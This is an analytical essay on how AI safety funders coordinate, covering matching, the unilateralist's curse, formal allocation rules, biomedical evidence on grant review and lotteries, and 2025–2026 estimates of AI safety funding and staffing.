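*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that individual donors hadn't started withdrawing, so there was no need to treat them as opponents. It also questions whether Good Ventures' share adequately reflected how much larger Good Ventures was than the other donors. I see a further problem if unfilled gaps carry over from year to year. If a funder fills half the remaining gap each year, an extra dollar from an individual this year reduces the funder's grant by 50 cents next year, 25 cents the year after, and so on, eventually cancelling out the whole dollar. Splitting then only delays displacement, although a delay of a few years is valuable if the work is urgent.

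GiveWell developed these policies for global health charities, whose needs it had studied closely. An AI safety funder often doesn't know how large a project's funding gap is, so it can't reliably pay half of it.

### What a match is worth

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. If a group accepts no more than half of its funding from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving calls these implicit matches, and has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches too. With a 40% limit, each outside dollar would allow only 67 cents more from Good Ventures.

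The extra dollar isn't free, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something else. Suppose that a dollar spent on Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants does 1 unit of good, and a dollar given to the group does v units. An outside dollar does v units directly and also moves a dollar of Good Ventures' money from a use worth 1 to a use worth v. Its total effect is

v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

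If the group is only as good as Good Ventures' marginal grants, v is 1 and the match adds nothing. If the group is twice as good, the outside dollar does 3 units of good.

Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. On the formula above, implicit matches could explain this if the recommended groups were 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal grants. But Coefficient Giving also cites good projects that Good Ventures won't fund, and the value of local money, since an organisation working on European policy benefits from having European funders. Some excellent projects are probably available to outside donors for these reasons, since a funder that avoids a whole category leaves even its best projects unfunded.

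The size of the advantage is much less certain. Coefficient Giving made the claim while recruiting donors who give at least $250,000 a year, and published no calculation. The claim is also about grants its own staff would select, so a donor choosing without advice can't assume the same advantage. And it dates from October 2025, before the new money of 2026 could fill the best of these gaps.

### When one mistaken funder is enough

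A harmful project creates the opposite problem to a shared favourite. It needs only one funder to like it, however many others have refused. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this makes harmful projects too likely to go ahead even when everyone involved wants only to do good. If each of N funders independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is

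1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten funders each independently have a 10% chance of error, the project gets funded 65% of the time. The most optimistic funder decides the outcome, much as an auction goes to the highest bidder, who has often overestimated what the item is worth.

In the fuller model, each person sees the project's true value plus a random error, and acts if the sum is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, at least one goes ahead about half the time. Slightly harmful projects are the hardest to stop, because a small error is enough to make them look worthwhile.

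Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence first, or hold a vote and accept the result. If they can't communicate, each could imagine how the others would vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting. If true values also have a standard deviation of 1 and average zero, the best threshold for acting rises from zero for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. So one of four funders should reject a project that looks mildly good, because the others have probably seen something worse.

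Vetoes cause the same problem in reverse. If ten funders all have to agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, they block it 65% of the time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that lone dissenters have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed it. They concede that following their principle throughout history might not have made things better overall, though they suggest people may remember successful dissenters more often than failed ones. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also warned that conformity could strengthen groups that are already powerful. For instance, funders who agree to respect one another's refusals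 could make it very hard for their critics to raise money.

The curse matters little for most AI safety grants, because a useless study wastes one funder's money and the others can ignore it. The 65% figure is alarming only for projects that do damage once any funder pays for them, such as publishing a method that makes AI systems more dangerous.

### When several funders are better than one

By the same arithmetic, a good project is more likely to be funded when there are more funders. If one funder misses a good project half the time, five independent funders all miss it about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The table compares this benefit with the curse and shows what happens if a project needs approval from two funders to start.

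| Independent funders | Chance of funding a harmful project | Chance of missing a good project | Chance of funding a harmful project if two must approve | Chance of missing a good project if two must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | – | – |
| 2 | 19% | 25% | 1% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 3% | 8% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 26% | 1% |

When any one funder can start a project, five funders are better than one if at least 40% of the projects are good, assuming a harmful project does as much damage as a good one does good. If harmful projects do ten times as much damage, at least 87% have to be good. It would make sense to let funders act alone on ordinary research and ask for a second approval when a project could do serious harm.

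These figures assume that funders make their mistakes independently, but funders may read the same reports, hire from the same organisations and ask the same people for advice. A comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of people who take all their opinions from one guru. Their agreement provides no more evidence than the guru's opinion alone, even though it looks like a broad consensus.

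To see the effect, suppose that with probability r all the funders share one judgement, and that otherwise they judge independently.

| Chance of a shared judgement (r) | Ten funders: chance of funding the harmful project | Five funders: chance of missing the good project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 27% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |

Correlation weakens both the curse and the protection against missed projects, but a little correlation weakens the protection much more. At r = 0.1, where funders mostly judge independently but occasionally all follow the same adviser, the harmful project is almost as likely to be funded as it is with fully independent funders, but the good one is more than twice as likely to be missed.

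By 2026, with a great deal of new money expected from AI companies' staff, donors faced a practical version of this question. They could help Coefficient Giving double in size or help build a second, equally large funder. The main argument for a second funder is that it would look at what the first one missed. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to recognise that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that a separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for some of that work. A second large funder would also protect grantees from depending on one organisation's judgement, and from losing all their funding if that organisation ran into trouble, as FTX did.

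On the other side, experienced grantmakers are scarce. A new funder might hire them from Coefficient Giving, which would weaken the older organisation without adding much independence. If two funders share half of their judgements in the sense above, the chance that both miss a good project is 38%, compared with 25% if they are fully independent. A single funder could also use some of the extra money to improve its judgement, or give separate teams separate budgets. In the game of Alder and Birch, a merger would end the waiting, because one funder with both budgets would always pay for the shared project.

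Supporters of a second funder can reply that two organisations are few enough to consult each other, which would prevent most double payments and let each warn the other about harmful projects. A single funder has nobody of similar size to object. But if two funders discuss their judgements too early, those judgements become more alike, so they should exchange facts and plans first, judge projects separately, and talk again before making a risky grant. This is similar to the advice in the comment about the guru: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." I find the case for a second funder persuasive for ordinary research, where missing good work is probably the worse mistake, provided that the second funder doesn't just recruit the same people as the first. For projects that could do serious harm, I find it persuasive only if the two funders consult each other.

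### What formal rules can guarantee

Funders could also agree to follow a rule that turns their preferences into grants. AI safety already has one such rule, the S-process, but economists and computer scientists have worked out what several others guarantee.

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding in 2018. Donors give what they like to each project, and a separate matching pool tops up the gifts c₁, c₂ and so on until the project has

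(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If ten people give $100 each, the project receives $10,000, of which $9,000 comes from the matching pool. If one person gives $1,000, the project receives only $1,000. In the basic model, this removes the temptation to leave giving to others, and projects reach the size that is best for the donors as a group. But one person could also collect the $9,000 for a project by splitting the $1,000 across ten accounts. A dozen foundations that know one another could gain extra matching without false accounts by agreeing to give to each other's favourite projects. The rule therefore suits many donors better than a few foundations, and somebody still has to provide the matching pool.

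Open Philanthropy had asked academics for ways to coordinate the giving of different foundations, as Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) note in *Funding Public Projects*. They recommend the Nash product rule. Each funder i contributes an amount Cᵢ and reports how much it values a dollar given to each project. Its utility, uᵢ, is the total value of all the grants by its own report. The rule chooses the grants that maximise

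u₁^C₁ × u₂^C₂ × … × uₙ^Cₙ

Multiplying the utilities protects funders with unusual tastes, because the product is close to zero if anyone gets almost nothing. The resulting grants are efficient, meaning no other set would be better for one funder without being worse for another. The rule also spends each funder's money only on projects the funder finds acceptable. If a funder contributes another dollar, the total going to those projects rises by at least a dollar, so the other funders can't cancel it out.

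The main weakness is that funders can gain by lying. Suppose that Alder and Birch each contribute $100,000. Alder values a dollar to its favourite project at 1 and a dollar to a shared project at 0.8, while Birch values only the shared project, at 1. If both are honest, the rule gives all $200,000 to the shared project, which is worth 160,000 to Alder. If Alder claims that the shared project is worthless, the rule gives $100,000 to each project, which is worth 180,000 to Alder. Evaluators in a shared funding round have the same incentive to lie. Brandl and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, in this setting, every efficient rule has this weakness unless it lets one participant dictate the outcome.

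*Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by assuming that donors care about whichever of their charities has the least money, after adjusting for how much they value each one. In the Nash model, by contrast, a donor who likes two charities equally doesn't mind if one of them gets everything. In the paper's example, a donor with $900 supports charities A, B and C, and a donor with $100 supports C and D.

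| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the money and divide it equally | $250 | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Each donor divides their own money equally | $300 | $300 | $350 | $50 |
| Nash product rule | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Balanced rule of Brandt and colleagues | $300 | $300 | $300 | $100 |

Pooling the money sends $150 of the larger donor's contribution to a charity they don't support. The balanced rule spends everyone's money on charities they chose, but moves the smaller donor's money from C, which already has plenty, to D. The balanced rule can help projects that have only one supporter. In another of their examples, ten donors with $30 each support the same popular charity, and each also supports a different obscure charity, which they value half as much. If they divide their money separately, the popular charity gets $200 and each obscure one gets $10. The balanced rule gives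 the popular charity $50 and each obscure one $25.

Under this rule, no donor or group of donors can gain by misreporting their preferences. The rule also doesn't need a central body to run it. If donors give in repeated rounds, each responding to what the others gave before, their combined giving approaches the balanced result, as long as the charities publish what they receive. GiveWell worried that running totals would encourage donors to wait, but the donors in this model have already set money aside and must spend it each round.

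The guarantees depend on Brandt and colleagues' assumptions about donors. A funder that would be happy if either of two research teams got the money doesn't want to balance its giving between them. Both the balanced rule and the Nash product rule also allow a project to receive any amount, however small. A safety study that needs $150,000 could get $90,000 under either rule, and its researchers might still have to take jobs elsewhere.

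## Evidence from other sciences on steering research and scoring proposals

Any rule for combining funders' preferences depends on funders being able to tell which projects are worth more, and on somebody doing the work once it is funded. AI safety has little evidence on either point. Biomedicine has much more, largely because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest single funder of biomedical research, holds decades of records on applications, scores and the papers that followed.

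### What scientists choose for themselves

Rzhetsky and colleagues (2015) used millions of biomedical papers and patents from a 30-year period to estimate how scientists pick their next subject. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018), a later paper from the same group, summarises their finding that as fields grew, scientists made more conservative choices and clustered around popular drugs and mechanisms, even though these yielded fewer publishable discoveries. This strategy is efficient in a young field, where little has been tested, but inefficient in a mature one. The group simulated thousands of other strategies that would have explored mature fields much more efficiently, at greater risk to each scientist.

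Scientists have good reason to avoid that risk. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), a study of biomedical chemists, explains that someone who extends an established line of work will very probably publish, while someone who tries an unusual combination fails more often and may look unproductive for a long time. Papers and patents mostly record successful work, so simulations based on them may understate how often the bolder strategies fail.

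The models of credit also predict that scientists will race each other to solve the most prominent problems. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how this racing affects the quality of the work. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures, where every entry has objective measures of the work's quality. For each of 20,434 structures, they used facts that a scientist would know in advance, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often other papers would cite it. They called this prediction the structure's potential.

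Hill and Stein then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. Teams working on high-potential structures were racing another team about 10% of the time, compared with 6% for the others. They finished more than two months sooner, and their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Controlling for size and complexity, in case important proteins are harder to solve, hardly changed the result. Comparing structures from the same laboratory reduces the quality gap to about 0.5 standard deviations and the time gap to about six weeks. The time gap is then no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, so the evidence for lower quality is stronger than the evidence for haste.

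Hill and Stein compared other researchers with structural genomics teams, which are publicly funded and solve a wide variety of proteins to fill gaps in what is known about protein structures. Only about 20% of these teams' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other researchers' structures, so the teams have less reason to race. As a protein's potential rose, the quality of their work fell less than that of other researchers. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly assigned researchers in several fields to be told that a hypothetical project was more or less competitive. Those who thought it was very competitive expected to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

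Later teams eventually recover most of the lost quality, but they usually have to run a new experiment, which costs about $120,000 for a typical protein. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving rushed structures. Much of that money went on duplicate work that slower first attempts would have prevented.

Scientists who come second in a race to a discovery lose less than winner-takes-all models suggest. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that came second received 21% fewer citations than the winners. Two teams with even chances can therefore each expect about 90% of the winner's citations, whereas Kitcher's chemists could expect only half the prize. Because this penalty for crowding is so small, fewer people will leave a popular problem than his model predicts.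 The real penalty may be larger, because a team that gives up before depositing its structure leaves no record in the archive.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The NIH mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues targeted calls, each of which typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) reports that NIH staff said they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where they had no active grants. Many AI safety funders also want to fill gaps, and the NIH calls are a large and well-documented attempt to do so.

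Myers used software that compares the topics of texts to score how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier publications, then looked at who applied. When a scientist passes up a generous call on an unfamiliar subject for a smaller one on a familiar subject, the choice shows how much money familiarity is worth to them. Allowing for competition from other applicants, he estimated that a change of one standard deviation in similarity was worth a fourfold increase in expected funding. The working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives this as an extra $1 million a year.

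One standard deviation is a fairly small change of subject. Myers gives the example of a scientist whose last paper tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Myers (2019) explains in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that scientists would want to expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, a change that is common in the data. None of the NIH's common grants is that large.

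The similarity of researchers' work to a call also affects whether they apply far more than money does. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So a call mostly attracts people whose work was already close to its subject.

Myers tested whether winners do what the call asked for by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the call's aims. Both effects faded after four to five years.

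Targeted calls may still be worth their extra cost, because Myers also found that more productive scientists tended to pursue them. His estimates may be too high for an average subject, because NIH staff issue calls for subjects that scientists have been avoiding. The estimates are also based on people with a record of publications, so they can't be used to work out how little a funder could pay to attract students who haven't yet specialised.

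*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) finds that research may have less impact when targeted money draws people away from subjects they know. It supports the view that the best way to promote a topic is to fund researchers already working on it. For a true gap, there may be no such researchers, and a funder then has to look for people with the closest experience and expect a slower start.

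### Whether reviewers agree with each other

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier and colleagues, 2018) reports a problem similar to what studies of other funders have found. Researchers usually measure agreement with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. It is 1 if reviewers agree perfectly and 0 if their scores have nothing in common. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites figures of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 for 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund.

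These figures are for the average of several reviewers' scores, so a single reviewer is less reliable still. If one reviewer's scores have a reliability of ρ, the average of k independent reviewers has a reliability of

kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a single reviewer's score has a reliability (ρ) of 0.2, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.43, and the average of twelve has a reliability of 0.75. Adding reviewers is expensive, and it helps less if their judgements aren't independent.

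Choosing different reviewers doesn't seem to help much either. *Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It tested whether agreement depended on reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, the research area, and several features of the application. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, for example, but most effects were small. The study is observational, so it can't rule out a larger benefit from a change these funders never tried.

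Reviewers agree much more about which proposals to reject than about which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* set a hypothetical funding bar and checked whether pairs of reviewers put each application on the same side of it. Pairs agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones, and reviewers' expertise made little difference. Part of this gap comes from the scoring scale, which has more room below the bar than above it, so two reviewers can give a poor application very different scores and still both reject it.

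Some disagreement between reviewers is useful. A statistician and a clinician may find different faults in the same trial, and *Registered report protocol* points out that no reviewer can know a whole field. But a funder who averages their scores loses the information about those faults unless somebody reads the comments.

### Whether scores predict results

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 and found that projects with better scores produced more. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that, in that study, a grant whose score was one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents.

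Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, took the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because by then the NIH seldom funded grants with worse scores. Among these, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants in the best two percentiles did tend to be cited more, but between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, scores predicted citations very poorly. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

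The two results are compatible because cutting a sample down to its best-scored fifth weakens any correlation. Suppose that across all applications, scores and results follow a normal distribution with a correlation of r. The scores of the best fifth are only k = 0.47 times as spread out as those of the whole group, and the correlation within the best fifth is

rk/√(1 − r² + r²k²)

If the correlation between scores and results is 0.2 across all applications, scores explain 4% of the variation in results. Within the best-scoring fifth, the correlation is 0.095, so scores explain 0.9%, which is close to what Fang and colleagues found. Li and Agha's sample included many grants that scored worse than the 40th percentile, which gave them a wider range of scores to compare.

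Scores can also be useful across thousands of grants even if they predict almost nothing about a single one. In the reanalysis, each extra percentile point (a worse score) went with 9.6 fewer citations on average. On that trend, a grant at the 5th percentile would have nearly 100 more citations than one at the 15th, a large difference given that the median grant had about 128. But individual results vary so much around this average that the trend rarely helps in choosing between two applications.

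Low agreement between individual reviewers is also consistent with these findings, because the scores in both analyses came from panels, and averaging removes some of the individual noise. Reviewers also agree most about weak proposals, which both analyses mostly leave out. Overall, reviewers have a modest ability to tell strong proposals from weak ones and very little ability to rank the strong ones.

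Even this modest ability may be partly an illusion. Well-known scientists tend to get more credit for similar work, so reviewers and later authors may both be responding to the same famous names. Fang and colleagues also note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH became stricter, which could create a correlation between scores and citations without any skill on the reviewers' part. Li and Agha, however, found that the year of award made no difference to their result. Both analyses also cover only funded grants, so they can't show how many worthless projects the reviewers kept out.

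### Drawing lots above a threshold

If reviewers can reject weak proposals but can't rank good ones, a funder could use a partial lottery. Reviewers decide which applications are good enough, and the funder picks the winners from those at random. Fang and colleagues suggest drawing from the top 20% of NIH applications.

Assuming a normal distribution gives a rough estimate of what a funder would lose. Suppose again that scores correlate at 0.2 with results, and that the funder can pay for a tenth of the applications.

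| How the funder chooses a tenth of the applications | Average result, in standard deviations above the average application |
|---|---|
| At random from all of them | 0 |
| At random from the best-scored fifth | 0.28 |
| The best-scored tenth | 0.35 |
| The tenth that will actually do best | 1.75 |

The lottery keeps 80% of the benefit of choosing by score. Whether the remaining 20% is worth the reviewers' time depends on how long they spend making fine distinctions between proposals. The much larger loss, from 1.75 to 0.35, comes from not knowing which projects will succeed, and a lottery doesn't reduce that loss.

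*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand as funders that have drawn lots among proposals above a threshold. It also points out that every proposal above the threshold has the same chance, so a clearly better one can lose to one that barely qualified. A funder could reduce this problem by funding the few outstanding proposals first and drawing lots only among the rest. That would suit the NIH data, in which the best two percentiles stood out.

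The best-documented recent trial is run by the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the UK. Since 2022, it has used a partial lottery to award research grants of up to £10,000. In one 2025 round, it made 212 awards from 1,200 applications (British Academy, 2025). Before the trial, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. Both shares then rose, and the academy announced in *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) that it would continue the lottery until 2028. Its chief executive said that rejected applicants were more accepting of the outcome, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

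This before-and-after comparison measures who applies and wins, not the quality of the research. The mix of applicants also changed, so the new mix of winners doesn't prove that the old reviewers were biased. The lottery may simply have encouraged applications from people who had expected to lose.

Other funders' results are similarly limited. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* reports that when the Volkswagen Foundation used partial randomisation, smaller fields' share of grants was closer to their share of applications. One German programme held its draw before peer review instead of after. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study that links this change to higher representation of women and a lower estimated cost.

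Nobody has yet shown whether lotteries produce better or worse research, and CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, a page from a coalition for reforming research assessment, describes their effects as largely unknown. Finding out would be hard, because a trial would need about 3,100 awards under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.07 standard deviations between the lottery and the best-scored tenth. At 212 awards a round, the British Academy would need 29 rounds to make enough awards for both methods.

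### Applying the evidence to AI safety

Changing subject is probably easier in AI safety than in biomedicine. Myers attributes the difficulty in biomedicine partly to laboratory equipment, a single piece of which often costs more than $100,000, and partly to years of specialised training. A machine-learning researcher who moves from one safety problem to another can usually keep the same tools. AI safety is also young, so following popular subjects may waste less effort than it does in mature parts of biomedicine. A call for proposals will still mainly reach people already close to its subject, so a funder should find out who they are before deciding how much to offer.

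It may also be worth paying people to move into a new field. In 2019 Myers knew of no grant meant to let scientists change the focus of their laboratory. BlueDot Impact's career grants now do something similar for people entering AI safety. The effect of an NIH call faded after four to five years, but that matters less when the work is only useful if it arrives within two or three.

AI safety's few large funders probably have more influence over researchers than we would infer from the NIH's figures. A biomedical scientist who dislikes a targeted call can usually propose something else to the NIH, but a safety researcher whose main funder changes its priorities may have nowhere else to apply. The funders' influence makes it easier to fill a gap, but also to move a whole field towards a mistaken priority.

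Short deadlines make the findings on racing more worrying. A later team can repair a hasty protein structure for about $120,000, but a company may rely on a hasty safety test to release a model before anyone repeats the test. Structural genomics suggests a partial remedy. Funders could pay some teams to cover neglected subjects and judge them on coverage and quality instead of on being first, though someone would still need to choose the subjects sensibly.

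The studies of scoring are harder to apply, because AI safety has no agreed measure of success. Citations are a poor measure even in biomedicine, and they are close to useless for a project that advises a government or prevents an accident. Without a measure of results, funders can check whether evaluators agree but not whether they are right. Funders would also need roughly 1,000 funded projects with known results to reliably detect a correlation as weak as the one Fang and colleagues found, which was about 0.09.

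AI safety evaluators may do better than NIH reviewers at initial screening, since the applications they see range from a student's first project to an established organisation's budget, and even a rough score can separate applications that differ widely. This is a reason to keep the first assessment quick and to give little weight to small score differences near the top.

A partial lottery could suit small grants of similar size, such as those for a few months of independent research. It would be a bad way to decide whether to fund a $100 million organisation, a team that depends on having its grant renewed, or a project that could do serious harm. With the applicants' permission, a funder could publish the list of projects that qualified but lost the draw. Other donors could use the list to find projects to fund, and a few years later anyone could compare the winners with the losers to see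 what the grants had changed.

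## Where AI safety money and people go

To fill gaps, a funder first needs to know what others are funding. Manifund's bulletin estimates how much each of thirteen funders and funding platforms gave to AI safety in 2025 and will give in 2026, and how many full-time-equivalent staff each has working on it. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
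|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100m | 12 |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | 1 |
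| GTR AI Safety Fund | not known | $10m | 2 |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the LTFF) | $1.2m | $4m | 1 |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | 140 |

On these figures, giving will more than triple in a year. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites earlier estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from the effective altruism movement in 2019. Those estimates used different definitions, so they give only a rough idea of the growth.

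Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of everyone's shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equally sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. So although the table has thirteen rows, the allocation of most of the money depends on what Coefficient Giving and a few others know about one another's plans.

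### How reliable the shares are

Some money appears in the table twice. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which now makes grants of its own. The LTFF is spending most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. The table also lists some funds separately even though they share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, is also providing $29 million for SFF's main 2026 round.

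The $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving is uncertain in a different way, because sources differ on what it covers. Manifund's profile of the funder describes it as money for catastrophic risks, which would include threats such as engineered pandemics. But the profile takes the figure from a recruitment post by Luke Muehlhauser, a senior member of Coefficient Giving's staff. In that post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures in AI grants alone, plus more from other donors. The true AI figure could therefore be lower or higher than the one in the table.

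Other entries are guesses based on little evidence. Longview's $200 million figure comes from hiring materials it has since taken down. Astralis's 2025 entry is blank, although it gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The table below shows how much Coefficient Giving's share changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|
| 2025, as listed | 72% |
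| 2025, if Astralis gave $30 million that year | 69% |
| 2025, without Coefficient Giving's general fund for catastrophic risks | 67% |
| 2026, as listed | 54% |
| 2026, if the OpenAI Foundation gives only $130 million | 58% |
| 2026, counting Moskovitz's SFF money with Coefficient Giving's | 56% |
| 2026, if a fifth of the $1 billion goes to risks other than AI | 48% |

Coefficient Giving provides about half of the money or more in every case. Its shares would be smaller if the table included government funding and the companies' spending on their own research. The table also leaves out in-kind gifts. For example, in October 2026 Nvidia committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for research in the UK.

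Public records don't yet show whether the 2026 figures are right. By 1 November, Coefficient Giving's database listed $287 million of grants for the year from the two funds that Manifund counts. Three other grants that Coefficient Giving had announced but not listed, including the one to Resolution, add at least $240 million. Public information therefore accounts for only about half of the expected $1 billion, with two months of the year left.

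Manifund also runs *Trace*, a database of individual grants. *Announcing Trace* reports that it covered $2.8 billion from more than 700 funders at its launch in August 2026. By November it covered $3.5 billion from more than 800. Some of this increase comes from finding older grants, so it doesn't measure growth in giving. According to the notes to *Trace*, AI does most of the sorting by cause and may get it wrong, and the developers guess totals for funders that don't report their giving. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the database has individual records for only 9% of an estimated $47 million.

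Grants can also be hard to find because of how a funder categorises them. The Packard Foundation's entry *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for international dialogues between AI safety scientists. The foundation filed the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under democracy, rights and governance, so someone looking for an AI safety programme there could easily miss both.

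### What researchers publish

Funders rarely sort their grants by research subject in enough detail to show which subjects get the most money. The best public breakdown, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers publications instead. A small team went through a year of alignment papers, posts on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research) and Twitter, then sorted about 800 links into research agendas. They spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects. Coefficient Giving paid for the review.

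The table counts the outputs listed under each main heading of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, excluding the separate lists for individual companies.

| Area | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping and monitoring models' behaviour, including their training data and goals | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations and attempts to make models misbehave | 183 | 24% |
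| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Interactions among several AI systems, people and institutions | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or align other AI | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

Nearly four-fifths of the outputs are in the first three areas. But the review covers only technical work against large unintended harms, so it leaves out policy and most work on misuse. Arb Research also says the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody already knows how to write a paper about. Any gap in the field is therefore likely to be in work the review doesn't capture.

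The categories also overlap. Work on getting AI to solve alignment appears under both the first heading and the sixth, and the team could have drawn the boundaries in many other ways. The review has some errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company the review covers, pointed out that the three outputs in the company's entry had working links but apparently invented titles, and that a listed critique didn't seem to exist. He suspected that a language model had made them up, and he didn't know how many other entries had the same problem. The counts are accurate enough to distinguish 44 from 3, but the difference between 5 and 8 may not mean much.

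### How many people work on it

The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same analyst had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022. He found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many staff worked on AI safety. The technical workforce grew by about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025, according to the curve he fitted.

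This count covers only people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses researchers elsewhere who do the same work. Readers also pointed out that it left out many Chinese groups. It also includes some people it shouldn't. A member of a Cambridge institute credited with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical list has two entries for Apart Research, one with 10 people and one with 40.

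Totals by subject are even less reliable, because each organisation gets only one technical category. The list counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability, but Arb Research also names Anthropic teams working on control, evaluations, safeguards and model welfare. A funder who used these totals would overestimate how many people work on interpretability and think that almost nobody works on control.

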